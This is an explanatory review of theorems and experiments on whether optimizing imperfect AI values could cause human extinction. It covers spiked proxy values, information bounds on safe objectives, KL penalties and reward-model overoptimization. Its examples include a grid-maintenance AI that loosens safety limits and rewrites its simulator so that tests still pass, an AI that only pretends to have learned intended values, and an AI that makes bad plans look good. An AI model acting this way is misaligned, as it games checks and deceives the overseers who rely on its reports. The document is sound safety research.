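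Now suppose humans don't consider any outcome perfect, and score each of the 40 survival outcomes 0.95. If the AI mistakenly gives a single lethal outcome a score of 1, it prefers that outcome to all others. One error is therefore the minimum needed to make the AI's values catastrophic, because an AI with no errors has human values, and those can't be catastrophic for humans.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this case with a railroad junction where two trains are approaching and an AI controls two switches. Humans score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting scored 0 makes the trains crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but scores the crash 1 prefers the crash, although it is wrong about only one setting in four. With 30 switches there would be about a billion settings, and the AI could agree with humans about all but one of them and still prefer a crash.

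| Human score for 40 survival outcomes | Human score for 60 lethal outcomes | Highest score the AI can give | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | 1 |

### What the 41 errors rest on

People survive in the same 40 outcomes in the first and third rows of the table, and like them almost as much in the third. The protection disappears in the third row because the survival outcomes no longer reach the maximum value.

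In the last row, scores have no ceiling. If the AI mistakenly scores even one lethal outcome at 1.1, that outcome ranks above every survival outcome, however many there are.

The number of errors we count depends on how we scale the AI's scores. Dividing them all by 1.1 doesn't change what the AI prefers, because every score shrinks by the same proportion. The lethal outcome now scores 1 and each survival outcome scores about 0.91. Humans score the lethal outcome 0 and each survival outcome 1, so the AI now disagrees with them about 41 outcomes instead of one.

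Cross and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the scale, so that 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best for humans and AI alike. This choice is legitimate and makes 41 the right count. But on that scale, an AI automatically makes the first 40 errors if it values even one thing more than human survival.

Those 40 errors can also be tiny. For example, the AI could score every survival outcome 0.99 and one lethal outcome 1. Almost anyone reading its scores would say it had made one terrible mistake and was otherwise fine.

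An AI that passes the test might still kill everyone, because the definition of catastrophic values excludes ties. Suppose the AI makes 40 errors, scoring 39 survival outcomes 0.99 and one lethal outcome 1. The lethal outcome then ties for the top score with one survival outcome, so the AI's values are not catastrophic by the definition. But a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with equal probabilities ends up killing everyone half the time, and another optimizer might do so every time.

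If the AI's only error is giving one lethal outcome a score of 1, the same Boltzmann optimizer chooses among 41 equally favored outcomes, and the chance of death is 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. The large survival region lowers the risk only because the AI is indifferent between these outcomes.

### The thin spike

The second framework allows outcomes to differ by degrees, as real ones do. Each outcome is a point in a continuous space, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Human and AI scores both change smoothly across this space and cover the full range from 0 to 1. The test ignores disagreements between the two scores up to a tolerance α, and requires larger ones to have a probability below β when the researchers sample outcomes.

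Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can always pass this test, whatever humans value and however small α and β are, provided neither is zero.

A one-dimensional example shows how the proof works. Let futures lie on a line from 0 to 1. From 0 to 0.9 people are alive and well, and humans give these futures a score of 1. After that, conditions get steadily worse, until at the far end nobody is alive and the score is 0. Set the tolerance at 0.02, and allow larger disagreements on less than 0.1 percent of the line. We can now build a catastrophic AI:

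1. Lower the whole plateau of good futures from 1 to 0.99. This is within the tolerance, so the test doesn't register it. (The proof also raises scores below 0.01 to 0.01.)
2. At the lethal end of the line, add a spike 0.0003 wide that rises to a score of 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a spike 0.0006 wide that drops to 0, so that the scores still use the full range.

The two spikes cover 0.09 percent of the line, so the AI passes. Its single favorite outcome is the one where everyone is dead.

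Because of the first step, a large plateau of survival outcomes gives no protection here. In the finite framework, the AI had to lower 40 perfect outcomes, and the test counted each one as an error. In the continuous framework, the AI can lower the entire plateau without any of it counting as an error, whether the plateau covers 9 percent of the line or 99 percent. If the finite test had ignored errors of 0.01 or less, it would have counted one error instead of 41.

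The plateau still helps if optimization pressure is limited. Suppose a Boltzmann optimizer uses the AI's scores and starts with equal probability everywhere on the line. The plateau is thousands of times wider than the spike and scores only 0.01 less, so the chance of landing in the spike doesn't reach 50 percent until k is about 1,530. If the spike were a thousand times thinner, k would have to reach about 2,260. The theorem covers only the limit as k grows without bound, and an AI that stopped at k = 1,000 would almost certainly leave people alive.

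If there is exactly one worst outcome and researchers always test it, the AI has to agree with them about it, which rules out fully catastrophic values. But the spike can move to a neighboring outcome that is almost as bad. Cross and colleagues note that η-catastrophic values still exist for every η above zero.

### Limiting the largest error

Both of these tests limit how often the AI is wrong. A test that limited how wrong it could be about any single outcome would protect much better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the basic result that if two ways of scoring differ by at most ε on every available option, the option chosen by the wrong one scores at most 2ε below the best option, as measured by the right one.

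To see why, let x be the AI's favorite option and y the humans' favorite. Then

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ f(y) − 2ε

The first and last steps follow from the limit on errors, and the middle step holds because the AI likes x at least as much as y.

With 40 survival outcomes valued at 1 and 60 lethal outcomes at 0, any limit below 0.5 on the AI's error about each outcome guarantees survival under unlimited optimization. If the AI were wrong by 0.49 about all 100 outcomes, every survival outcome would still score at least 0.51 and every lethal one at most 0.49. An AI that is fairly wrong about everything can therefore be safer than one that is wrong about only a single outcome. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the survival region, and would be the same with one survival outcome and 99 lethal ones.

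Cross agrees that a limit on the largest error rules out the most severe cases, but doubts that anyone could enforce it. The largest error can depend entirely on the scores in one tiny part of the outcome space, so researchers would have to know that no part contained an error above the limit. Finding only small errors in the examples they tested wouldn't establish this.

### The right list at the wrong exchange rate

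The third framework uses attributes again and covers the kind of error that Neth thought was missing. The AI now values everything humans value, and more of any attribute always raises its score. It differs from humans only in how much of one attribute it would give up for another. Cross and colleagues call such values a *tradeoff proxy*.

Their example is an AI that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Expensive ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. The owners hope for a sensible compromise, but some AIs that care about both would serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

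The theorem uses the *Pareto frontier*, the set of achievable states in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another. An AI that values every attribute always ends up on this frontier, because anywhere else it could increase one attribute without reducing any other. If the achievable states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human score of η or less. So the worst outcome such an AI could produce is the frontier point with the lowest human score.

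To apply this to survival, suppose an AI cares about people and computing. It has 100 units of resources, each billion people need 5 units, and the rest goes to computing. The state with no people and 100 units of computing is on the frontier, because adding one person would reduce computing slightly. The theorem then implies that some AI valuing human life would choose to have no humans.

Such an AI needn't be strange. If it values a billion people as much as 4 units of computing, supporting them takes resources it values more than it values them, so it keeps nobody alive. If it values them as much as 6 units, it supports as many people as it can. It values the same things in both cases, and a modest difference in how much it values people relative to computing determines whether everyone lives or dies.

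These exchange rates are constant, and people's own values rarely work like that. If the AI's concern for people grows with the square root of their number, the first few matter far more to it than the last few. With p for billions of people, let its score be

100 − 5p + √p

The maximum is at p = 0.01, or 10 million people. Humanity would survive, but more than 99 percent of the people now alive would be gone. Someone who accepts only outcomes in which most people live would reject this one as firmly as they would reject extinction.

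People would also be safer if they were useful. If computing needed a few thousand human technicians, a world without people would have less computing than a world with them. The world without people would then be worse on both counts, so no AI that valued both computing and people would choose it, however it weighed one against the other.

Full catastrophe is harder to reach in this framework because it requires the worst achievable state to lie on the frontier. In the example, the worst state has neither people nor computing, and an AI that wants both would never choose it. The AI could still kill everyone without being catastrophic in the strict sense, because the computing would add something to the human score. Cross and colleagues describe the shapes that allow full catastrophe as possible but not very natural. They say the same of shapes that allow no harm at all, for instance when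 the attributes never compete for resources.

### Possible is not the same as likely

All of these theorems prove that some values that pass a test are dangerous, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such values. Cross and colleagues call the spiked values in their proof unnatural, and they expect that the most natural proxies would be well aligned under a strict test.

This caveat weighs heavily against the spike. An AI with spiked values agrees with humans almost everywhere but holds the opposite values at one arbitrary spot. It resembles the memorizing networks in Belrose and Pope's parody, which ordinary training did not produce even though an enormous number of them exist. The spike is therefore poor evidence that a trained AI would kill people. Still, because such values are possible, no test of how often an AI agrees with humans can guarantee that unlimited optimization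 of its values is safe.

To calculate the probability of catastrophe, we would need to know how likely each possible set of values is. Cross considers a simplicity prior, which treats simpler values as more probable. But how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. A programming language could have a one-letter command for the spiked values and need a thousand pages for human ones. According to Cross, the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes. Measuring values therefore raises the same problem as measuring futures. One remedy he suggests is to find a language whose measure of simplicity matches the biases of a real training method.

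Tradeoff errors can arise without such contrived assumptions. People who share the same values often disagree about how much of one to give up for another, and an AI could easily learn the right values but weight them somewhat wrongly. The third framework is therefore more worrying for survival, even though its strict catastrophes are rarer. In that framework, the chance of extinction depends on how much the AI must give up to keep people alive and on how its concern for them changes as their number falls.

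Other work treats the AI's errors as random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether optimizing a proxy backfires depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how often very large ones occur. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm.

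An invented example shows why the tail matters. Each of a million outcomes has a true value and an error, both drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an AI picks the outcome with the highest sum. That sum is typically about 6.9, and about half of it is true value, so the AI has done well for people despite its errors. If one outcome, chosen at random, is instead given an error of 100, the AI will pick it, and its true value will on average be 0, the same as if the AI had picked at random.

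If people survive in most of the million outcomes, they will probably survive in that one too.

But the errors may not be random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the true goal. It finds that if both have light tails, the dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. It also gives an example, with heavy-tailed errors and a light-tailed goal, in which optimization does go too far. Human survival depends a good deal on which futures the AI misjudges most. An AI that overrates the futures where it controls the most land, energy and materials will tend to pick ones in which people have lost what they need to live.

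## How much must be specified to keep a capable agent safe

Another measure of aim error is how much developers would have to tell an AI about human values before they could safely let it optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quantifies this in bits.

Their result is about *consequentialist* objectives, which score an AI only on the outcome it brings about, such as curing cancer. An objective that rewards copying a doctor's actions is *deontological* in their terms, because it scores the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because developers can reward a cure without knowing how to find one. But leaving the method open is also dangerous, because the AI may find one that nobody thought to forbid.

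### Two agents that know nothing about human values

Marklund and colleagues compare two agents whose developers have told them nothing about what people want.

An agent that knows nothing about the world is useless but harmless, because doing serious damage takes skill. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would fall over and lie there. The best result we can expect from such an agent is called the *contemporary value* because it is roughly what the world was worth before anyone deployed an AI.

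The other agent understands the world extremely well and pursues an arbitrary goal. Suppose a superintelligent robot sees through a camera, and a second random network scores each image. The robot does everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images. The scores have no connection to people, so the world that produces such images may look nothing like ours. The *primordial value* is the best result we can expect from a capable agent with an arbitrary goal.

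Marklund and colleagues think the contemporary value is usually far above the primordial value. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

This gap is a precise statement of the dispute about outcome space. If we sample *behavior* at random, survival is extremely common, because nearly every sequence of random movements leaves the robot on the floor and kills no one. If we sample *goals* at random and let a capable agent achieve each one, survival may be rare. Optimists who say that most futures contain people are usually thinking of something like the first kind of sampling and pessimists of the second, so both can be right about the proportion they have in mind.

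The paper's more practical example is a company that uses an AI to maintain the software for an electricity grid. An AI acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted. Suppose instead that a superintelligent AI aims to reduce outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages fall, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The company could fix this loophole once someone noticed it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

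### Is an arbitrary goal really so dangerous?

Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is low. Their theorem doesn't prove this premise, which is the one an optimist would most want to attack. A common defense of the premise is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will take power from people whatever its goal is. Thorstad challenges this defense in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

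Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since become less comfortable with making the premise part of a definition, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) replaces both baselines. The upper baseline is now the value of the world if nobody deploys the AI, because random actions aren't harmless everywhere. Pressing buttons at random does little damage in most offices, but it might do a lot in a missile silo. The lower baseline is now the value of a history of the world that is unconnected to human preferences and as simple as possible to describe.

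They illustrate the lower baseline with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Their example is a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. Filling every cell at random takes only 12 characters of Python code to describe, apart from some fixed wording. The result will practically never be a city, let alone the city a player would most hate, which for someone with a phobia of spiders might be one where every building looks like a giant spider. The lower baseline is therefore a catastrophe for someone who has spent years building a city, but much better than what a malicious agent would do.

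The authors explain that their earlier baseline relied on nonobvious facts about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The new definition avoids this but also makes no prediction about such an agent. It measures how far the AI has undone the benefits people now enjoy. An AI could undo a large share of them while leaving everyone alive.

### The price of a safe objective

The theorem in the earlier paper gives the least information about human values that an objective must contain if a capable agent is to reach the safety threshold. Let T be the threshold, s the primordial value and a the *attainability*, explained below. Then

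bits ≥ D / a

where

D = T · log₂(T / s) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T) / (1 − s))

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it measures how much better the objective has to do than an arbitrary goal. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of the world could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might turn out. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

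The wedding example shows where the formula comes from. Some of the couple's guests have dangerous allergies. The couple must send the caterer written instructions before anyone knows which of a million towns the wedding will be in, and each dish can be made in only one of those towns. Once the caterer learns the town, she makes the available dish that ranks highest according to the instructions. Suppose also that chance alone decides whether each dish is safe, independently of the others.

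Under these rules, a good hint for one town is useless in the next, so the couple need a separate hint for each of the million towns. D is the number of bits in each hint. The attainability is one in a million, so dividing D by it multiplies D by a million. The primordial value is the share of dishes that are safe, because a caterer given arbitrary instructions would in effect pick a dish at random.

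Say the couple will settle for a 50 percent chance of a safe meal, and 0.1 percent of dishes are safe. Then

D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 4

and the instructions need at least about 4 million bits. The table gives the minimum for other shares, and for a couple who insist on a 99 percent chance.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Bits needed for a 50% chance of safety | Bits needed for a 99% chance |
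|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 million | 9.8 million |
| 10% | 740,000 | 3.2 million |
| 40% | 29,000 | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 0 | 920,000 |
| 90% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

(These figures use the exact bound for the toy case. The general theorem adds half a standard deviation to the primordial value, which makes the minimum lower.)

The bound vanishes once the share of safe outcomes reaches the threshold, because an arbitrary goal is then already good enough. Below the threshold, a larger safe share lowers the bound, but unevenly. Increasing the share a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, cuts the bound for a 50 percent chance of survival by about four-fifths. A further fourfold increase, to 40 percent, cuts the remaining bound by 96 percent. But few people would accept a 50 percent chance of human survival, and at a 99 percent chance the optimist needs nearly all outcomes to be safe for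 the bound to be small.

Safety depends on the share of safe outcomes among those a capable agent would reach. A billion safe recipes wouldn't help the couple if no town had the ingredients for them. In the toy case, the share among outcomes the agent would reach equals the share among all outcomes, but only because chance decides which dishes are safe. A real AI may favor futures in which it controls more land and energy. People could then survive in nearly all possible futures but in very few of those that an AI with an arbitrary goal would choose. In the finite model of Cross and colleagues, however, every outcome that humans rate as perfect adds to the protection, even if no AI would choose it.

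### Four million bits is about one novel

Four million bits is half a megabyte, or roughly the text of one novel. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and much of it is about what people want. The toy case therefore doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach.

Marklund and colleagues think the amount that must be specified to keep a capable agent safe is prohibitive. In their example of an AI that maintains software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test results. They suggest specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and an adequate contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

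The terabytes are hard to justify from the paper's own mathematics. The paper shows that D grows with the number of bits needed to *pick out* a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are and very little on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits will pick one out, however long its full description is. For the hint to take a terabyte, only about one outcome in 2^8,000,000,000,000 could be safe. That may be plausible if we count arrangements of atoms, but not if we count modest changes to today's world, so the answer again depends on the measure.

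Attainability is a better reason to expect a large number. Any one exact record of everything that will ever happen to a piece of software has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the chance were one in 10^15, the 4 million bits would become 4 × 10^15 bits, or about 500 terabytes. This multiplication is valid only if the AI can't apply what it learns about one outcome to another.

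An AI may also learn something from feedback that its developers didn't intend. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using people's choices between short clips of play. Players need to climb a ladder to reach a key, so people preferred clips in which the character was getting up the ladder. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there. It had treated climbing the ladder as the goal rather than as a way to reach the key, and more comparisons of the same kind, interpreted in the same way, might only have reinforced the mistake.

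### Is survival easier to specify?

Real couples write "no nuts" instead of a million hints. This rule works in every town because dishes with nuts are dangerous for the same reason everywhere.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorem leaves out this kind of generalization, and they prove a second one that allows for an extreme form of it. They sort outcomes into groups so that all outcomes in a group have the same value, and the value of one group gives no information about the value of another. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable *group*. If the caterer can make some nut-free dish in every town, and all nut-free dishes are equally safe, then a is 1 and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 4.

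The authors doubt that real generalization helps this much, arguing that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no more attainable than any one of its members and the factor of a million or a billion remains. In the couple's case, all the nut-free dishes would be available in the same town and none anywhere else.

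That is reasonable for narrow groups, such as two software records that differ by one character, but much less plausible for a group as broad as the futures in which people are alive. People could survive with or without fusion power, under one world government or two hundred, on a warmer planet or a cooler one. An AI that couldn't reach some of these futures could probably reach others.

Suppose there are a million survival outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one of them is attainable is

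1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and the minimum becomes about 6 bits. With 10 million survival outcomes the chance is 99.995 percent. This is a real advantage of a large survival region, and the couple's original problem hides it. The more varied the ways to survive, the surer we can be that at least one of them is available, and an AI that cared about survival as such could choose it without having a separate instruction for every situation.

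The theorem assumes that the agent already knows which outcomes belong together. Survival seems unusually likely to meet this assumption, because people who disagree about justice or beauty nearly always agree about whether their neighbor is alive, and human writing covers the subject thoroughly. The order of training also helps. Language models learn human concepts early, and a short instruction can draw on them, whereas in the theorem developers fix the objective before the AI learns about the world.

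But the AI would have to group futures the way people do. All living humans make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so by most physical measures a world where everyone has just died is almost identical to one where everyone is fine. An AI that judged futures by their overall physical similarity to the present would put both in the same group. Even an AI that grouped futures the way people do might settle for whichever surviving-human future needs the fewest resources, such as one where humans exist only as frozen embryos.

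The second theorem also requires all outcomes in a group to be equally good. This suits someone who cares only about survival. Anyone who also wants people to be free has to divide the group, so that a comfortable zoo and a democracy fall into different groups. Each division requires more information, and the smaller groups may be harder to attain.

Specifying survival could therefore take far fewer bits than specifying flourishing, perhaps few enough to fit in a sentence that an AI already understands. This favors the optimist more than the paper's discussion suggests. But the theorem shows only that objectives with too little information fail, so having enough information doesn't guarantee success. An AI can also understand the sentence perfectly and still pursue a different goal.

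### Goldilocks' Law

If developers can't supply enough information, an agent that maximizes the objective does worse than one that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent between these two extremes can do better than both, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*.

The constrained agent starts by treating the best plans available to someone who knows nothing as equally likely. It then uses the Boltzmann formula to shift probability toward plans that score well on the proxy. According to the theorem, for any amount of information about human values, even a thousandth of a bit, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure let the agent beat the contemporary value.

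An invented example shows the rise and fall. Half a million plans are worth 0.6 to people, another half a million are worth 0.4, and one plan kills everyone and is worth 0. The proxy scores every plan correctly except the lethal one, which it scores as 1.

| Optimization pressure | Average value to people | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.58 | about 1 in 10,000 |
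| 20 | 0.59 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.03 | 95% |

At low pressure, the agent mostly moves from the mediocre plans to the good ones, because there are so many of both. At high pressure, the single mistake dominates its choice. Of the levels in the table, 20 has the highest average value, but people who care mainly about survival would choose a lower level, because going from 10 to 20 raises the average by less than 0.02 and makes extinction about 60 times as likely.

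The law requires that some of the plans that look equally good to an ignorant agent are in fact better than others. If they are all equally good, choosing among them gains nothing. The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests, because it proves only that some helpful level of pressure exists. It does not show how to find that level or how much it helps, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of human values plus random noise, but a real proxy may be wrong in the same direction every time.

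### Staying close to a safe starting point

One of the two mitigations Marklund and colleagues propose is to constrain what the agent can do. Developers of language models often do this already, by penalizing a model for straying from a reference model or by stopping training early. Quantilizers work on the same principle.

The penalty may protect less than it seems to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the starting point is a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. A sensible predictor can't be certain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take. If it gives one such action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that is certain to take that action incurs a penalty of only about 10 bits (log₂(1,000) ≈ 10). The penalty would be infinite if the agent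 were compared with the people themselves instead of the model.

Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, an agent can follow a nearly optimal plan for its flawed objective at a small total penalty. This is possible because the predictor is especially slow to rule out simple behavior, and "get as much reward as possible" is simple to describe. Adding training data reduces the problem extremely slowly because new kinds of simple events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. To test part of the argument, the team trained an agent with a penalty for straying from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent exploited the model's failure to rule out simple behavior, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

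They suggest starting from a different kind of imitator, one that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

### Asking before acting

Marklund and colleagues also propose letting the AI keep learning what people want after it starts work, and this other mitigation, too, involves asking for help. People could correct the AI as they watched it act, and it could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings. In his lecture notes, Van Roy retells the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. Van Roy writes that things could have gone well if the genie had first asked, "are you really sure? even food?"

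The information bound shows how much a well-timed question can reduce what the couple must specify. They needed 4 million bits because they had to plan for a million towns. If the caterer could phone them once she arrived, they would have to advise her about only one town, which takes about 4 bits for a 50 percent chance of a safe meal and about 10 bits to be sure.

However, the agent has to ask before it acts, and it needs a reason to ask. An agent that maximizes a fixed proxy has no reason to check whether the proxy is right. The people who answer also need to understand the question. An operator who heard that the grid AI wanted to "recalibrate 4,000 sensor limits" might well approve the change without understanding what it would do. Van Roy adds that judging long, complicated plans may take more human effort than anyone can supply, and suggests that AIs could help by debating which plan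 is better.

It is also unclear how far the warning applies to current AI systems. The paper's abstract extends its results to any objective that modern AI development produces, but its conclusion is more cautious. It notes that developers usually stop training a system and then deploy it with fixed settings. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimize anything while it works, though it might behave as if it did, and the paper leaves open when it would be safe.

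Carlsmith argues that developers don't need to build AIs with long-term consequentialist motivations that people would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He finds this most reassuring for AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds something stronger. The safety of those systems depends on how they act on their learned objectives under the moderate pressure that developers apply.

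## What experiments with image generators and reward models show

Existing AI systems show on a small scale what happens when a system optimizes for a concept learned from examples. The concepts are modest, such as what a face looks like or which of two answers people would prefer, but researchers can vary how strongly they optimize for them and observe the results.

### Faces with noses

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) introduced the example of faces. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining minds that completely lack one human value. Grace points out that human faces could be called fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose doesn't look at all like a typical human face. But image models trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. On thispersondoesnotexist.com, which displays computer-generated portraits, she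 found almost no blatantly unusual faces, although she once saw one made of neon green goo.

Grace thinks people who leave boredom out when they write down human values from memory are making the same kind of mistake as children who leave out the nose when they draw a face from memory. She guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile*. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get a lot of things slightly wrong than to omit one entirely. If people also learn their values partly from examples, then ordinary disagreements between people may come from errors of the same kind and of a similar size, and developers could shrink an AI's errors with more data. Grace makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have learned the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

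Soares replied on Twitter that someone should wake him when "the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but objected that if you ask an AI for the most face-like thing possible, you won't get a human face.

Both could be right, because Grace was describing typical images, which come from sampling, and Soares was describing the highest-scoring image, which comes from optimizing. Anyone with an image model can test this difference.

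### What happened when people tried it

The website used StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs.

One commenter took "most face-like" to mean "most probable". The random numbers follow a bell curve centered on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter fed this list to a version called StyleGAN2-ADA and posted the result, a normal human face.

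Another participant pointed out that the most probable list of numbers doesn't necessarily produce the most probable image, because many lists might produce nearly the same image and their probabilities would add up. A proper test would need a generator that can also run backward, from images to numbers.

A more serious objection was that an optimizer looks for the highest-scoring thing rather than the most probable one. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, while the most probable essay under a language model might be a single word. For faces, the equivalent test would be to search for the image that the discriminator scores highest.

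Nobody in the discussion reported running that search on StyleGAN, but people on both sides expected it to go badly. One predicted images at least as weird as those from DeepDream, an older technique that alters an image to strengthen a neural network's response and often fills the image with nightmarish shapes. A defender of Grace's analogy agreed that optimizing only for a classifier's score works badly, but said that people who want usable pictures don't optimize that way. The normal face from StyleGAN2-ADA is therefore good evidence for Grace's claim about typical output, but it doesn't test Soares's prediction.

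Many newer image generators combine the two approaches. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Developers can add a classifier that nudges each step toward a chosen label, such as "face". In the ideal case, the probability of each image then follows the Boltzmann formula, where p is the probability that the diffusion model would produce the image unaided, g is the classifier's score and k is the strength of the nudging. At k = 0 the result is Grace's typical image, and as k grows without limit it approaches the one Soares had in mind. Developers choose a moderate k, so the diffusion model's training on real photographs keeps the image realistic. The defender of the analogy mentioned that in planning systems of this type, stronger nudging produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

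A critic replied that this protection works for faces because the training images are full of them. The critic predicted that a classifier would have great trouble getting a good face out of a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces. The critic thinks most good futures would also look strange to us, so an AI that stays close to familiar things couldn't reach them.

This objection is much stronger for flourishing than for survival. An AI that stayed close to its training data might never create a utopia, since a wonderful future may resemble nothing in that data. It would probably still leave people alive, because a world with living people in it resembles nearly all of the data.

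### Which comparison is fair?

An earlier version of the dispute over faces began when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their basic motivation. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a machine that recognized expressions better than people do would not mistake a microscopic smiley for a happy human.

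If Yudkowsky was right, that universe would contain no people, so the dispute was also about survival. Hibbard's answer relied on how well the machine would classify the things it met. But a machine that classifies well can still give its highest score to something that doesn't belong in the category, as with the program whose most catlike image looks nothing like a cat.

Several people doubted that a sensible agent would look for the highest score. One commenter wants a good romantic relationship but isn't searching for the partner who would most strongly activate his "awesome relationship" concept. Another suspected that an image designed to excite the human brain's face-detecting circuits as much as possible would look pretty horrifying too. Human concepts may be as brittle as an image classifier's, and people get by because they rarely search for extremes.

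Training can do this kind of search even if the AI itself never does. In a common design called actor-critic learning, one network chooses actions and another scores them. The scoring network improves as long as people keep supplying labels. If they stop while the network that chooses actions keeps training, that network will tend to find actions that the scoring network overrates.

Portraits are also easier to check than futures. Almost anyone can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a face, but not whether a complicated plan will leave us alive, and an AI might make a bad plan look good.

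Mistakes in portraits also do little harm. When a website produces a deformed face once in a million tries, the user can reload the page. But if an AI makes 100,000 decisions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that people survive them all is only about 90 percent.

### A reward model under pressure

With language models, researchers have measured what happens between a typical output and the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so a large model took their place:

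1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. Whatever it preferred counted as better.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. The team trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons.
4. A language model optimized its answers for the proxy's score, while the team kept track of the gold score.

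They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. They measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For best-of-n,

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n

which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

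As the pressure increased, the proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If d is the square root of KL and the original model's average gold score is 0, the gold score R closely followed

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

α roughly measures how useful the proxy is at first, and β measures how quickly it goes wrong. The team derived the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

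In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, or four times the KL. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the score peaks at 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain disappears at a KL of 25, but nobody would get that far with best-of-n, because it would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each training step starts from where the last one ended. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

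Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. More data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from the original worked like stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

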